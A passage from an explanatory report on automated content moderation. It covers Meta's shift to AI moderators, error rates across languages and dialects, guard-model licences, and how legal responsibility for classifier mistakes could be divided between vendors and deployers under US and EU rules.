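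BSR had no reliable count of how many posts in each language broke the rules, so it could not calculate error rates. It suggested that the Arabic classifiers might make more errors on the Palestinian dialect, but left that for Meta to investigate. It did find that each wrongful removal added a strike to the user's account, and that strikes could make later posts harder to find. A successful appeal removed the strike, but users who never appealed kept it.

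Meta said that by June 2025 it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. It dropped a plan to give users more specific reasons for strikes, which BSR had wanted partly so that users could appeal more easily. It also decided not to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, citing limited resources. Meta added that publishing its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings.

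### Meta's move to AI moderation in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would expand its use of advanced AI systems in moderation and rely less on outside contractors. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to deploy them only where they consistently did better than existing methods, and to keep people involved in high-risk decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. The announcement included no error rates by language.

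Staff told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that the change had gone badly. They said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rules (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more violations.

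Both accounts can be true, because an average can improve while results for a minority get worse. In this invented example, 90% of decisions concern languages the filter handles well.

| | Share of decisions | Human error rate | AI error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served languages | 90% | 10% | 8% | 20% fewer mistakes |
| Other languages | 10% | 10% | 15% | 50% more mistakes |
| All decisions | 100% | 10% | 8.7% | 13% fewer mistakes |

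A manager who looked only at the bottom row would see progress even if staff who work on the second group saw a serious decline. The two sides may also be comparing the systems with different people. Meta's figure compares them with its human reviewers in general, many of whom may be bad at judging an unfamiliar dialect. Employees who handle difficult cases may be thinking of a specialist who used to get those cases right.

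Neither account shows how well the systems work outside English. The employees spoke anonymously, and people who deal with complaints see a lot of failures. Meta has not said how it decided which answers were correct or how many languages its test covered. Publishing the two error rates for each language, with the number of cases, would answer most of these questions.

Meta's moderation models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. If those reviewers often mistook harmless Arabic posts for terrorist content, a model could learn to do the same. Meta could avoid this by having people who speak the relevant dialect check the old labels. The same report says that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.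 Even a company of Meta's size can therefore depend on another vendor's model, and switching models changes the errors its users face.

Civil-society groups expect the harm to fall mainly on poorer countries. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, a network of digital rights organisations, notes that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included staff who worked on harmful content. Citing Meta's past failures, it argues that users in the Global South will be hit hardest. The prediction is reasonable, but the old system, which relied much more on people, produced the failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia. Well-tested AI moderation could be an improvement in a language for which Meta had almost no reviewers.

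When their accounts are wrongly restricted, powerful users can get a person's attention in ways that a shopkeeper cannot. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained that Meta was restricting its posts. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or face a daily fine of about $98,000. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring anyone. According to Wallace, Meta's measures included a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

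### Contracts, liability and appeals

Licences for guard models usually leave the deployer responsible for testing. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard and the Qwen Team released Qwen3Guard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides no warranty and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate for their purpose. Meta's Llama licences contain similar terms. These terms are understandable for free software, whose makers may not know who runs it, but they allow a vendor to list 119 languages and owe nothing to a deployer who finds that the model fails in one of them.

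In the US, a person whose post was wrongly flagged by a vendor's filter, or who received abuse that the filter missed, would usually find it hard to sue either the vendor or the deployer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and from many over what the platforms remove. It also gives some protection to companies that supply filtering tools.

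Hospitals have more responsibility for the tools they use. The federal civil rights rule on discriminatory tools applied to organisations that receive federal health funding, including most hospitals, even when a vendor built the tool. In judging whether a hospital had made reasonable efforts, the health department said it might consider the hospital's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating its tools. A small hospital whose vendor gave it no information would therefore face a lower standard than a large one that ignored a warning.

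A similar rule for safety classifiers would need different wording, because the hospital rule's duty to identify risky tools covered only tools that use personal traits as inputs. A text classifier receives only the words, so it could discriminate against speakers of a dialect without using race as an input. A rule based on measured error rates would cover that case.

The European Union gives users of online platforms stronger rights to appeal. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must tell users why it restricted their content and whether it used automation. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot decide the complaint by automation alone. The automatic rejection in the Al-Shifa case would not satisfy this rule. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, so the right covers some misses as well as wrongful removals.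 Users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

These rights have gaps that matter for reused filters. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules. Under the act, a newspaper's comment section might not count as an online platform if it is only a minor part of the service, and newspapers were among Perspective's main users. The complaint rules also generally don't cover a guard model that blocks a question in a private chat with an AI assistant, because nothing in the chat is published. A successful complaint obliges only the platform to act. The vendor has no duty to the author and may never hear about the mistake.

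### Vendors or deployers

The best argument for making vendors responsible is that only they can fix the most serious failures. A deployer can move a threshold, but it usually cannot retrain a hosted model that ranks romanised Hindi text no better than chance. Vendors can also test much more cheaply, as the 850 labels in the earlier example show. A small forum might not have anyone who can read all the languages its users write, but a vendor that advertises support for those languages could reasonably be expected to find people who can.

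But a vendor's test cannot cover every deployer's users. In the earlier example of the news site and the gaming forum, banter alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 21%. Strict liability could also lead vendors to stop supporting languages they expect to handle badly. Speakers of Amharic could then have no filter, or one that a deployer runs without the vendor's support. Free services might close sooner, since their owners would take on legal risk for no revenue.

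Deployers decide whether a wrongful flag leads to a minute of review or the loss of the author's account. They also know their users and can reverse a decision. A vendor's improvements may not help anyone unless deployers act on them. Some hospitals, for example, still run Epic's older sepsis model.

Deployers have weak incentives to look for errors among small groups. If 2% of a company's customers write in a certain language, losing a few of them hardly affects its revenue, and testing the filter in that language may cost more than those customers bring in. The targets of abuse may not be customers, so failing to protect them may not reduce revenue either. A deployer with no legal duty to look for these errors can save money by not testing for them.

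Dividing the duty between vendor and deployer according to what each can do seems better than placing it all on one of them. A vendor should test each language it advertises and publish both error rates, number its versions, and give notice before it changes or closes a service. A deployer should test a random sample of its own messages before letting the filter remove anything, choose the threshold, and have a person hear appeals. It should also tell the vendor how many decisions it reversed in each language. Counts are enough to reveal a pattern, so the deployer would not have to share private messages. A vendor that received these counts from 1,000 customers could notice a problem that no single customer could see.

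This division does not settle who is responsible for a language that the vendor does not advertise and the deployer has not tested. If nobody has to test it, both companies can avoid responsibility by ignoring the people who speak it. A regulator could prevent this by requiring large platforms to measure missed abuse in every language in which they offer their service, whether or not they run a filter in that language.
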